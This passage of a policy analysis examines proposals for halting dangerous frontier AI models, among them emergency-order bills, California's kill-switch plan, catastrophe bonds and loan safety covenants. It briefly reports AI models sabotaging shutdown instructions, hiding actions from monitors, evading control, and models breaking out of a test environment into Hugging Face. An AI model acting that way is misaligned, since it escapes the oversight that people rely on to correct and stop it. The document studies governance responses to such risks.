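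Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. The department may have had evidence it did not disclose. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." But a week after the order, the government had still given no official explanation, and a bipartisan group of House members wrote to demand one, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. In July, Kessler told Congress that the controls rested on national security and were a step towards objective standards for all frontier models, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

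The order shows that a government can stop a model within hours. But Anthropic could not have avoided it by passing a test, because the government had not set one. The order was also a poor match for the danger, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access.

### From a bad assessment to an emergency order

The most detailed federal alternative is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The order could therefore apply to a model that a company had never sold, which the European Commission would find it difficult to restrict.

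The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

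The emergency power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which is odd because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training.

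Suppose an IVO assesses a developer of this size and concludes that its safeguards against weapons misuse are too weak. The bill would then require or allow these steps:

| Step | Deadline | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department | At least every six months | Must |
| The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the problems | 14 days after receiving the report | Must |
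| The IVO gives its opinion on whether this is enough | 7 days later | Must |
| The developer sends the department the main findings and the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report | Must |
| The department requires an extra assessment | Any time | May |
| The IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary | 72 hours after determining that one exists | Must |
| The Secretary issues a provisional order | None | May |
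| The Secretary holds a hearing and decides the developer's challenge | 30 days after the developer applies | Must, if the developer applies within 10 days |
| The Secretary issues a final order | While the provisional order is still in force | May |
| The Secretary renews the final order | Before its 90 days run out | May, with a new finding |
| The Secretary lifts the order | When its stated conditions are met or the danger has passed | Must |

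The bill's duties mostly concern gathering information and ending an order, while every step that would stop a model is optional. If the IVO reports that a disaster is imminent, the Secretary can decline to act and need not explain why in writing. Bank supervisors, by contrast, must give a written explanation when they keep a critically undercapitalised bank out of receivership.

The same gap appears earlier in the process. A developer must describe its response to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to carry them out. The developer could reply that it planned no changes, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, forward that opinion to the department, and still meet its reporting duties. The department must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but that clause is among the rules for licensing IVOs and may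 apply only to them.

If a new ability or a change to the model invalidates an earlier favourable finding between regular reports, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report, which must address whether the danger is imminent. The developer and the IVO then each have seven days to respond.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Officials must review these reports, but the bill does not require them to forward any to the Secretary. So if a developer is too small to need an IVO, nobody would have a duty to refer its model for an emergency order.

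The IVOs' standard also gives them wide discretion. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of both probability and size. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so an IVO could find the safeguards acceptable and have no duty to refer the model, although many people would reject those odds. The Secretary could still act, because the power to issue an order does not depend on weighing the benefits.

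### How the order would run

A provisional order takes effect as soon as the department serves it on the developer. The Secretary must normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

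The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide and then five days to issue a final order. If the developer requests it on the day it receives the order, the decision is due by day 30 and the provisional order lapses a week later.

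The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the department were one day late, it might lose the power to stop a model it still considered dangerous.

A final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the order is not renewed, the model returns. Bank law also has a 90-day limit, but inaction there leads to a failing bank's closure.

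The bill's exit conditions are better than those of most company pauses in 2026. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

### Copies, successors and court challenges

A company under an order might try to continue with a slightly different model, so the FRONTIER Act extends the order to any version made by altering the original's weights, for example by further training, compression or merging with another model. The order also covers a new model if the developer, after receiving the order, trains it in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Otherwise, the developer could use the suspended model to teach a new one the same abilities.

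The clause does not automatically cover every similar model. If the developer had trained a smaller model on the original's outputs before the order arrived, the Secretary would have to name that model separately. The same applies to a model trained from scratch with the same data and methods, even though it might be just as dangerous.

The developer could not avoid the order by selling the model either, because an order also binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them continue the banned activity. It would do little about weights the company had already published, because it would not bind a stranger who had downloaded them and was acting alone.

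A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. It might therefore spend 45 days without its model before a judge considered the strength of the evidence. Once the final order was issued, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear the case. Filing the lawsuit would not suspend the order. The judge could suspend it or set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

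Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The prison term may matter more to executives than the fines, which their company could pay for them.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

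This clause seems meant to prevent another Fable 5 episode, but it might not. The Commerce Department justified its export order in that case on national security grounds. Anthropic could have argued that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, in which case the clause would have made the order unenforceable. The government could have replied that it feared a smaller harm, so the clause did not apply. The department would then have more freedom to use vague older laws against a moderate danger than against a catastrophic one.

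The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, and the clause making federal orders exclusive applies only to federal officials. California might therefore be able to give itself the power to order shutdowns, but not to require the audits it would use to decide when to order one.

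### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) set out how this could work in a framework for lawmakers. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

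Under one option in the framework, an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports and independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

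The agency could seek fines, a ban on new model releases until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This approach comes closer to an automatic trigger than the FRONTIER Act does, because an official can show that an evaluation is missing without having to predict a disaster. It would also cover rushed tests. SecureBio had four business days to examine Astra, which a regulator could have treated as a reason to delay the next release.

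Under the framework, lawmakers could limit the agency by making it go to court for each remedy, barring it from relying on its own view of the risk, or requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. If a danger were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic later turned its ideas into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which it has been pitching to lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, citing Politico, describes how it would work. An independent evaluator that believed a catastrophe was about to happen would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

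An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the framework. But according to the press accounts, the power to block a model depends on the danger of a catastrophe. If those accounts are complete, the draft omits one of the framework's best ideas, to block new releases when a developer has skipped an evaluation.

### Acting first or waiting for something to happen

California's November 2026 recommendations would let state officials stop a model immediately, with court review afterwards. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of humans losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. After each order, the state's emergency services office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance, UA.News reports.

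It is less clear whether officials would have to let the developer act first. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. That condition would protect a cooperative developer from a needless order, but it could delay intervention if the company promised to act and then did too little. The recommendations would also require developers to show that they can shut their models down, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

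Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their most powerful systems. After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown.

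Some qualifying incidents need not harm anyone. These include cases in which a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The other kind is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The bill therefore sets a much lower bar than the FRONTIER Act, but officials must wait until an incident has occurred, so a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would not be enough.

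The definition of an incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the company could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. Lawmakers could avoid this argument by stating that the exclusion no longer applies once a test affects outsiders.

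| Proposal | Condition | Decider | Speed | Scope | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | On delivery of the order, usually after notice | Development, release and internal use | The order states one; the order also lapses unless renewed |
| AEGIS draft | Much the same level of risk | Federal judge, on the Commerce Department's evidence | After the judge rules | Release | Press accounts mention none |
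| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | At once, with court review afterwards | The least restrictive measure that removes the danger | The imminent danger has passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A qualifying incident has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | On the Secretary's order; an appeal does not suspend it | Mainly systems that the company offers to outside users | None stated |

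The AI Kill Switch Act has the weakest rules for ending an order. Its orders have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show to have one lifted. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

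None of these proposals would stop the model in the earlier example just because it scored 64% on a test with a failing mark of 60%. An official or a judge would still have to decide that the score, together with other evidence, showed an imminent danger, and under the AI Kill Switch Act even that finding would not be enough.

### Is the bar too high?

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that posed a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit, and it counts each incident separately. If a model helped criminals carry out five attacks on hospitals that each cost $300 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

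A limit based only on the size of the harm can also give strange results. A 50% chance of $900 million in damage is an expected loss of $450 million, while a 2% chance of $5 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. The government could act on the smaller expected loss, if 2% counts as a material risk, but not on the larger one.

Supporters of a high bar can reply that suspension is an extreme measure. Fines, lawsuits and criminal law can deal with many smaller harms, and a lower bar would give officials more chances to shut down a model by mistake. A complete suspension also hurts customers who rely on the model and have done nothing wrong.

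The FRONTIER Act's threshold is also lower than it first appears. It concerns what a model could foreseeably do, so it can be met before 50 casualties occur. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon arguably presents such a risk as soon as novices can use it. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly and ask whether somebody was about to make the weapon, which would make the threshold much harder to meet.

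The case for a lower threshold is strongest for partial restrictions. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, but the Secretary must find the same catastrophic risk to switch off one dangerous feature as to suspend the whole model. A threshold of $100 million for a narrow restriction and $1 billion for a complete suspension would fit the consequences better. The exact figures would still be guesses, but a mistake at the lower threshold would do less damage.

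### Could the government abuse the power?

The Fable 5 order made this objection more persuasive. Months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the resulting lawsuits had mixed outcomes. No public evidence shows that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in retaliation, but it gave no reasons, so outsiders could not rule that out.

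Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the episode as an exercise of arbitrary power, based on one narrow way around the model's safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the order in an analysis of AI law and free speech. A shutdown affects speech because it stops people from using the model for lawful research and writing as well as for crime.

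The usual reply is that the government has already used such a power without any public standards. Rozenshtein, a law professor, contrasts the "standardless export letter" with Amodei's proposal for a blocking power based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to legislate because a later president can easily undo an executive order. On this view, refusing to create a shutdown power would leave developers exposed to shutdowns with less protection.

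The FRONTIER Act would have improved on what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger in the order, state what would end it, and send a copy to Congress within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the information behind the order. Lutnick would also have had to publish the reasons for a final order, with secrets removed.

However, the Commerce Secretary would both make the decision and judge any challenge to it. The bill requires the Secretary to consult an official, but the Secretary appoints that official. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval, although the judge may have to rule on a technical dispute that experts have not settled.

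Whether to wait for a judge before shutting down a model depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose a judge takes three days to rule before a shutdown, while a review after an immediate shutdown takes ten. A dangerous model left running does $300 million more harm than good each day, and shutting down a safe model costs $20 million a day. Waiting then costs $900 million if the alarm is true, and acting at once costs $200 million if it is false. If the judge always decides correctly, an immediate shutdown is better when more than two in 11 alarms are true.

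The temporary restriction in Anthropic's framework, which ends unless a court upholds it, is a sensible compromise. The government could act within hours, but it would soon have to defend its evidence before a judge the Secretary did not appoint. Giving the court ten days, for instance, would leave much less room for abuse than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. A Secretary who wanted to help a favoured developer could ignore an IVO's referral, and none of the FRONTIER Act's protections against a wrongful order would prevent that. Requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within 72 hours would make favouritism easier to detect. The Secretary could still refuse, but would have to sign the decision before its consequences were known.

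### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither federal bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Lieu had said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the congressional session ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The AEGIS Act was still a draft.

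California's recommendations had no legal force either. State legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until one of these proposals passes, a US official who wants to stop a dangerous model quickly will have to persuade its developer or stretch an older law, as the Commerce Department did in June.

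## Safety triggers in loans, insurance and supply contracts

A developer and its business partners could write a safety trigger into a contract without waiting for a legislature. No publicly available loan or supply contract with an AI developer seems to contain one, although these contracts attach large consequences to other things.

Law Insider's *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026) reproduces the agreement for a $20 billion loan to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Its covenants have headings on debts, sanctions, corruption and changes to the nature of the business, but none on AI safety. Anthropic published 33 contracts and other documents when it registered for its stock market listing in October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue and some of Amazon's on computing capacity.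 Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts, so they could contain a safety trigger that outsiders cannot see. Lawyers who advise on such loans don't seem to expect safety triggers. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025) urges lenders to adapt their covenants to AI companies, but discusses only financial covenants.

A safety law might still affect a loan indirectly. The SpaceX loan has a covenant on compliance with laws. If a developer broke California's SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, a lender with such a covenant could argue that the developer had also breached the loan, though loan agreements often excuse minor violations.

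### Who could hold the right

Lenders can use their usual remedies if a borrower breaches a safety covenant, but they have little reason of their own to do so. They may also lack the bargaining power to get such a covenant. Semafor reports that Anthropic resisted giving financial information to lenders who were considering $4.6 billion of its debt, and that some of them declined to lend. A company that resists sharing its finances with lenders is unlikely to show them its safety tests. Semafor also notes that when a large company guarantees a developer's debt, lenders rely on the guarantor's credit instead. The guarantor then has more reason than the lender to ask for a safety covenant.

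An insurer pays for accidents, so it has a direct reason to care about safety, at least up to the limit of the policy. It can inspect the developer, charge more after a failed test or refuse to renew, but these measures don't affect a developer without insurance. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding catastrophes from the policy, without doing anything to prevent them. Anthropic has warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

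Large customers could refuse to pay for a model that fails a test. Two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A business that gives a model access to its systems has good reason to want the model tested. But a suspension also hurts a business that has built products on the model, and customers have less reason to worry about unreleased models, which they don't use.

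Computing suppliers have the most power to enforce a pause, because switching off the chips can stop training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a report that Anthropic owes most of its computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A supplier with such a contract would therefore lose little during a pause, but the developer would keep paying. At the Amazon contract's average rate, Anthropic would owe about $1.3 billion for six weeks of idle chips.

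NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that some suppliers also sell competing models. These suppliers might welcome an excuse to switch off a rival model, while others own shares in the developer and might overlook a failure. A supplier should therefore not decide whether the model failed.

A trustee acting for the public would have neither problem. The contract would name the trustee and let it enforce the safety terms, and the trustee would owe its legal duty to the people exposed to the danger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the existing body closest to this. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. But the trust works through directors, who must also consider shareholders, and thezvi concludes that the founders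 and employees together can overrule it.

A trustee may still be too lenient, because it depends on the developer for information and loses nothing if it misses a danger. It also has no loan to recall or chips to switch off. The most promising arrangement therefore combines an outside tester who declares the failure, a trustee who can insist on the consequence, and a lender or supplier who carries it out.

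### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers struggle to price extreme AI risks because they have no record of past losses, and a single disaster could cost more than any of them can pay. In January 2026, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposed that developers turn to investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly *coupon*, much like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe occurred before the bond ended, the investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the damage.

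The proposal considers three kinds of payout trigger. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, allows a faster payout but may not be a real catastrophe. The third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody then has to prove which developer was at fault, but careful developers help pay for careless ones. The article suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would confirm liability before anyone received it.

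To reward safety, each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. A failed test could lower the developer's rating and immediately raise its costs, before any disaster.

The proposed price is

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

where the expected loss is a yearly share of the investors' money, and the multiple pays them for uncertainty. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple between 4 and 6, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

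The 2% expected loss is a guess, and the coupon depends heavily on it. With a multiple of 5, an expected loss of 1% gives a coupon of 6%, while 4% gives 24%. Testers can rate a developer's safeguards, but nobody has the data to estimate how many disasters better-rated safeguards would prevent. Investors may also ask for a higher coupon because an AI disaster would probably push down their technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers acknowledges this and suggests that investors could hedge by betting against those shares.

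Safer developers would save little on premiums at first. If the safest developer paid 10% of its cover each year and the least safe paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year, far less than the $2 billion that the developer in the earlier example stood to lose by pausing a release. Governments could require more cover. At the same rates, the difference on $5 billion of cover would be $200 million a year.

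Investors can also lose only what they put in, a problem that a larger fund would not solve. Someone with $1 million in the bond loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $500 million or $500 billion, so the bond's price reflects the likelihood of a disaster much better than its severity. Similarly, thezvi writes that Anthropic's ordinary bonds would do no better than the company's shares if AI killed everyone.

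AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this might show that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But it might show only that investors could not tell when the bonds would pay out.

### Enel's missed target

Some bonds have a trigger that works like the pricing grid in a loan. A *sustainability-linked bond* pays a higher interest rate if the borrower misses an environmental target. Enel, an Italian energy company, issued the first one in 2019. In a later Enel issue, which the business association WBCSD describes, the target was to cut direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023.

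When Enel missed the target, the interest rate on ten of its bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. The extra cost was about €25 million a year, which the energy finance institute IEEFA put at 1% of Enel's interest costs and 0.1% of its earnings. The total over the life of the bonds could reach €96 million. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the increase was only 0.05 percentage points on a €13.5 billion credit facility linked to the same target.

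Enel had a good excuse for missing its target, because the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than planned after Russia invaded Ukraine. A lender with discretion might well have waived the interest increase, but Enel did not try to avoid paying it, according to GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB*. The target was numerical, which left little room for dispute, and the increase cost too little to be worth contesting.

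If missing a target costs little, a company also has little reason to meet it. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* says investors have long been wary of these bonds because the targets seemed unambitious and a miss was hard to imagine. Enel's miss is partial evidence against this, as are earlier ones that GlobalCapital lists by the Greek utility Public Power Corporation and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen, because they show that some targets were hard enough to miss. They don't show that the penalty made any company try harder, and one investor told the magazine IPE that misses like Enel's could weaken companies' motivation.

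The extra interest also goes to investors instead of the people harmed by the emissions. On the day Enel announced the increase, one of the affected bonds did better than a similar bond without the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. A lender to an AI company could profit from a failed safety test while the public bore the risk. That is tolerable if the lender cannot influence the test result, and the profit gives the lender a reason to collect the extra interest.

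The penalty for an AI developer could be much larger than Enel's. Anthropic can pay the chipmaker Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". That 4-point increase is 16 times Enel's and would cost about $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. So Anthropic has already accepted a large automatic increase in a contract where its partner wanted one.

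### The clause that Microsoft and OpenAI deleted

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI once contained a trigger with far larger consequences. If OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only technology that fell short of AGI.

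That definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that a 2023 agreement reportedly set a financial test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants would find this test easier to apply, but it doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a system is.

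OpenAI also had an obvious reason to declare AGI early. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, and they reduced the consequences of one. Microsoft (2025) explained that it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 at the latest.

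The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they dropped the clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, including Amazon, while Microsoft wanted to be sure of its access. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

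The panel dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest, but it couldn't stop the two companies from removing the clause. Both disliked having so much money depend on an uncertain judgment, and they didn't need anyone else's consent. A developer and its lender could delete a safety trigger just as easily if no one else had to agree.

### A safety covenant, clause by clause

The following draft applies these lessons to a $10 billion loan to the developer in the earlier example. The figures are illustrative.

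| Clause | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Test | A tester chosen by the trustee gives the model 2,000 questions on making biological weapons. A score of 60% or more is a failure. The tester may exclude a question only if it listed that question as leaked before the test began. |
| Test dates | The tester tests every model in training or use each quarter, and again within 30 days before a release. If the developer makes a test more than seven days late, it counts as a failure. |
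| Signed certificate | Within one day of scoring, the tester and the chief executive sign the result and send it to the lender and the trustee. If the chief executive refuses, the tester's signature is enough. |
| Cure period | The developer has 30 days to pass one retest on new questions, or to add safeguards that the tester cannot defeat in 3,000 independent attempts. |
| Consequence | From the date of the certificate, the developer may not release the model or borrow more under the loan. After 30 days without a cure, the interest rate rises by 2 percentage points. If the developer releases the model anyway, the lender must demand full repayment when the trustee tells it to. |
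| Waiver | The lender and the trustee must both agree in writing. The same rule applies to any change in these terms. |
| Exit condition | The restrictions and the extra interest end when the tester certifies that the developer has met either condition for a cure, even if the 30 days have passed. |

The lender keeps the extra interest, so it has a reason to collect it. It has less reason to recall the loan, which is why the trustee can require it to. Here is how one failed test would run:

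| Day | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model answers 1,280 of the 2,000 questions correctly, or 64% | It fails |
| 1 | The tester and the chief executive sign the certificate | The developer cancels the release planned for day 7 and cannot borrow more |
| 3 | The developer claims that 250 questions had leaked; without them, the score is 59% | The tester had not listed them, so the failure stands |
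| 14 | The model scores 62% on a retest with new questions | It fails again |
| 24 | The developer adds a filter, and the tester gets past it on attempt 1,100 | No cure |
| 31 | The cure period ends | Interest rises by about $550,000 a day |
| 40 | A rival releases a similar model, and the developer offers the lender $30 million for a waiver | The lender accepts, but the trustee refuses |
| 61 | A better filter withstands 3,000 attempts, and the tester certifies the result | The developer may release the model, and the interest rate falls back |

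The decision on day 40 is reasonable for the lender, because $30 million is worth almost two months of extra interest. Without the trustee, the developer could have released the model with a filter that the tester had already beaten.

The extra interest is only about $16 million, which is trivial compared with the $2 billion cost of a pause. Most of the pressure comes from the threat to recall the loan. In the earlier example, the developer would gain $1.5 billion by releasing the failed model. If it could replace the $10 billion loan for five years at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher, the extra interest would be $1 billion, so releasing the model would still be profitable. A richer developer might not need a new loan. Anthropic, for example, had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026.

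A developer would find it harder to buy its way out of a matching clause in a supply contract, because even a rich developer cannot quickly replace a large block of chips. If the tester certified a failure, the supplier would stop running that model until the exit condition was met. The supplier could let the developer use the chips for other work in the meantime, or add the lost time to the end of the contract, so that the developer did not pay for capacity it was barred from using.

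## How triggers are waived and how waivers can be made harder

In the draft loan, the developer offered $30 million for a waiver, and only the trustee had a reason to refuse. Most triggers have no trustee, and the people who could enforce them often gain by not doing so. They can avoid enforcing them in several ways.

### Four ways to undo a trigger

Suppose again that the model scores 64% in June on a test with a failing mark of 60%. Whoever can enforce the pause may *waive* the breach, formally excusing the failure. The company may instead *amend* the rule beforehand, for instance by raising the failing mark to 70% in May. Anthropic made this kind of amendment when it dropped its general pledge to pause.

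The people who mark the test can also *decline to make a determination*, perhaps by ordering another study of the leaked questions, so that there is no failure to excuse. Or everyone can *ignore the result* and let the launch go ahead even though the failure is on record.

A waiver has a date and a signature, so the public can hold someone responsible for it. An amendment is often public too, but it can look like a routine update. If nobody formally decides whether a trigger has been met, there may be no record. A rule that makes only formal waivers difficult will probably lead people under pressure to use these less visible methods.

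### Why both sides may prefer to renegotiate

A waiver doesn't have to involve weakness or corruption. The economist János Kornai described how firms in socialist economies paid little attention to losses because they knew the state would cover them. Economists call this a *soft budget constraint*. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a bank that cares only about profit can have the same problem.

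Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a project without knowing how good it is. A good project repays the loan with a profit after a year. A poor one has paid nothing by then and needs another $1 billion to finish, after which the bank gets $1.3 billion. The bank would never knowingly have financed the poor project, which loses it $700 million overall. But once the first $1 billion is spent, the bank lends the second, because finishing the project cuts its loss from $1 billion to $700 million.

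In general, if each loan is 1 unit and the bank expects to get back Π from a finished poor project, after the cost of monitoring it, the bank compares

Π − 2 (if it refinances) with −1 (if it stops)

The bank refinances whenever Π is more than 1, although it profits from the project only if Π is more than 2. Managers gain from finishing a project even when the bank loses, so those with poor projects apply for loans. They would not apply if they believed the bank would stop funding them, but they can work out that it will refinance.

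Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money between two banks, so that the first cannot pay for the rescue alone. The first bank must then offer the second a share of the return, which gives the first less reason to monitor the project closely. Suppose this reduces the expected return from $1.3 billion to $0.9 billion. Refinancing no longer pays, so the threat to stop becomes believable and managers with poor projects don't apply. This works even though the second bank is no stricter than the first.

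An AI developer that has spent $3 billion on training faces a similar choice when its model fails a test. It cannot recover the money, and customers are waiting. Its regulator may prefer a release with hurried safeguards to the loss of a useful product. If the regulator allows that release, the next developer has less reason to prepare its safeguards before training. A public-spirited regulator does not solve this problem. In the lending model, the difference between having one lender and having two grows if the single lender wants what is best for society, presumably because it also counts the manager's gains from finishing.

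### Europe's deficit fines

European Union rules limit a government's budget deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). A country that stays over the limit goes through a series of steps that can end in a fine. The European Commission recommends each step, and national finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide whether to take it.

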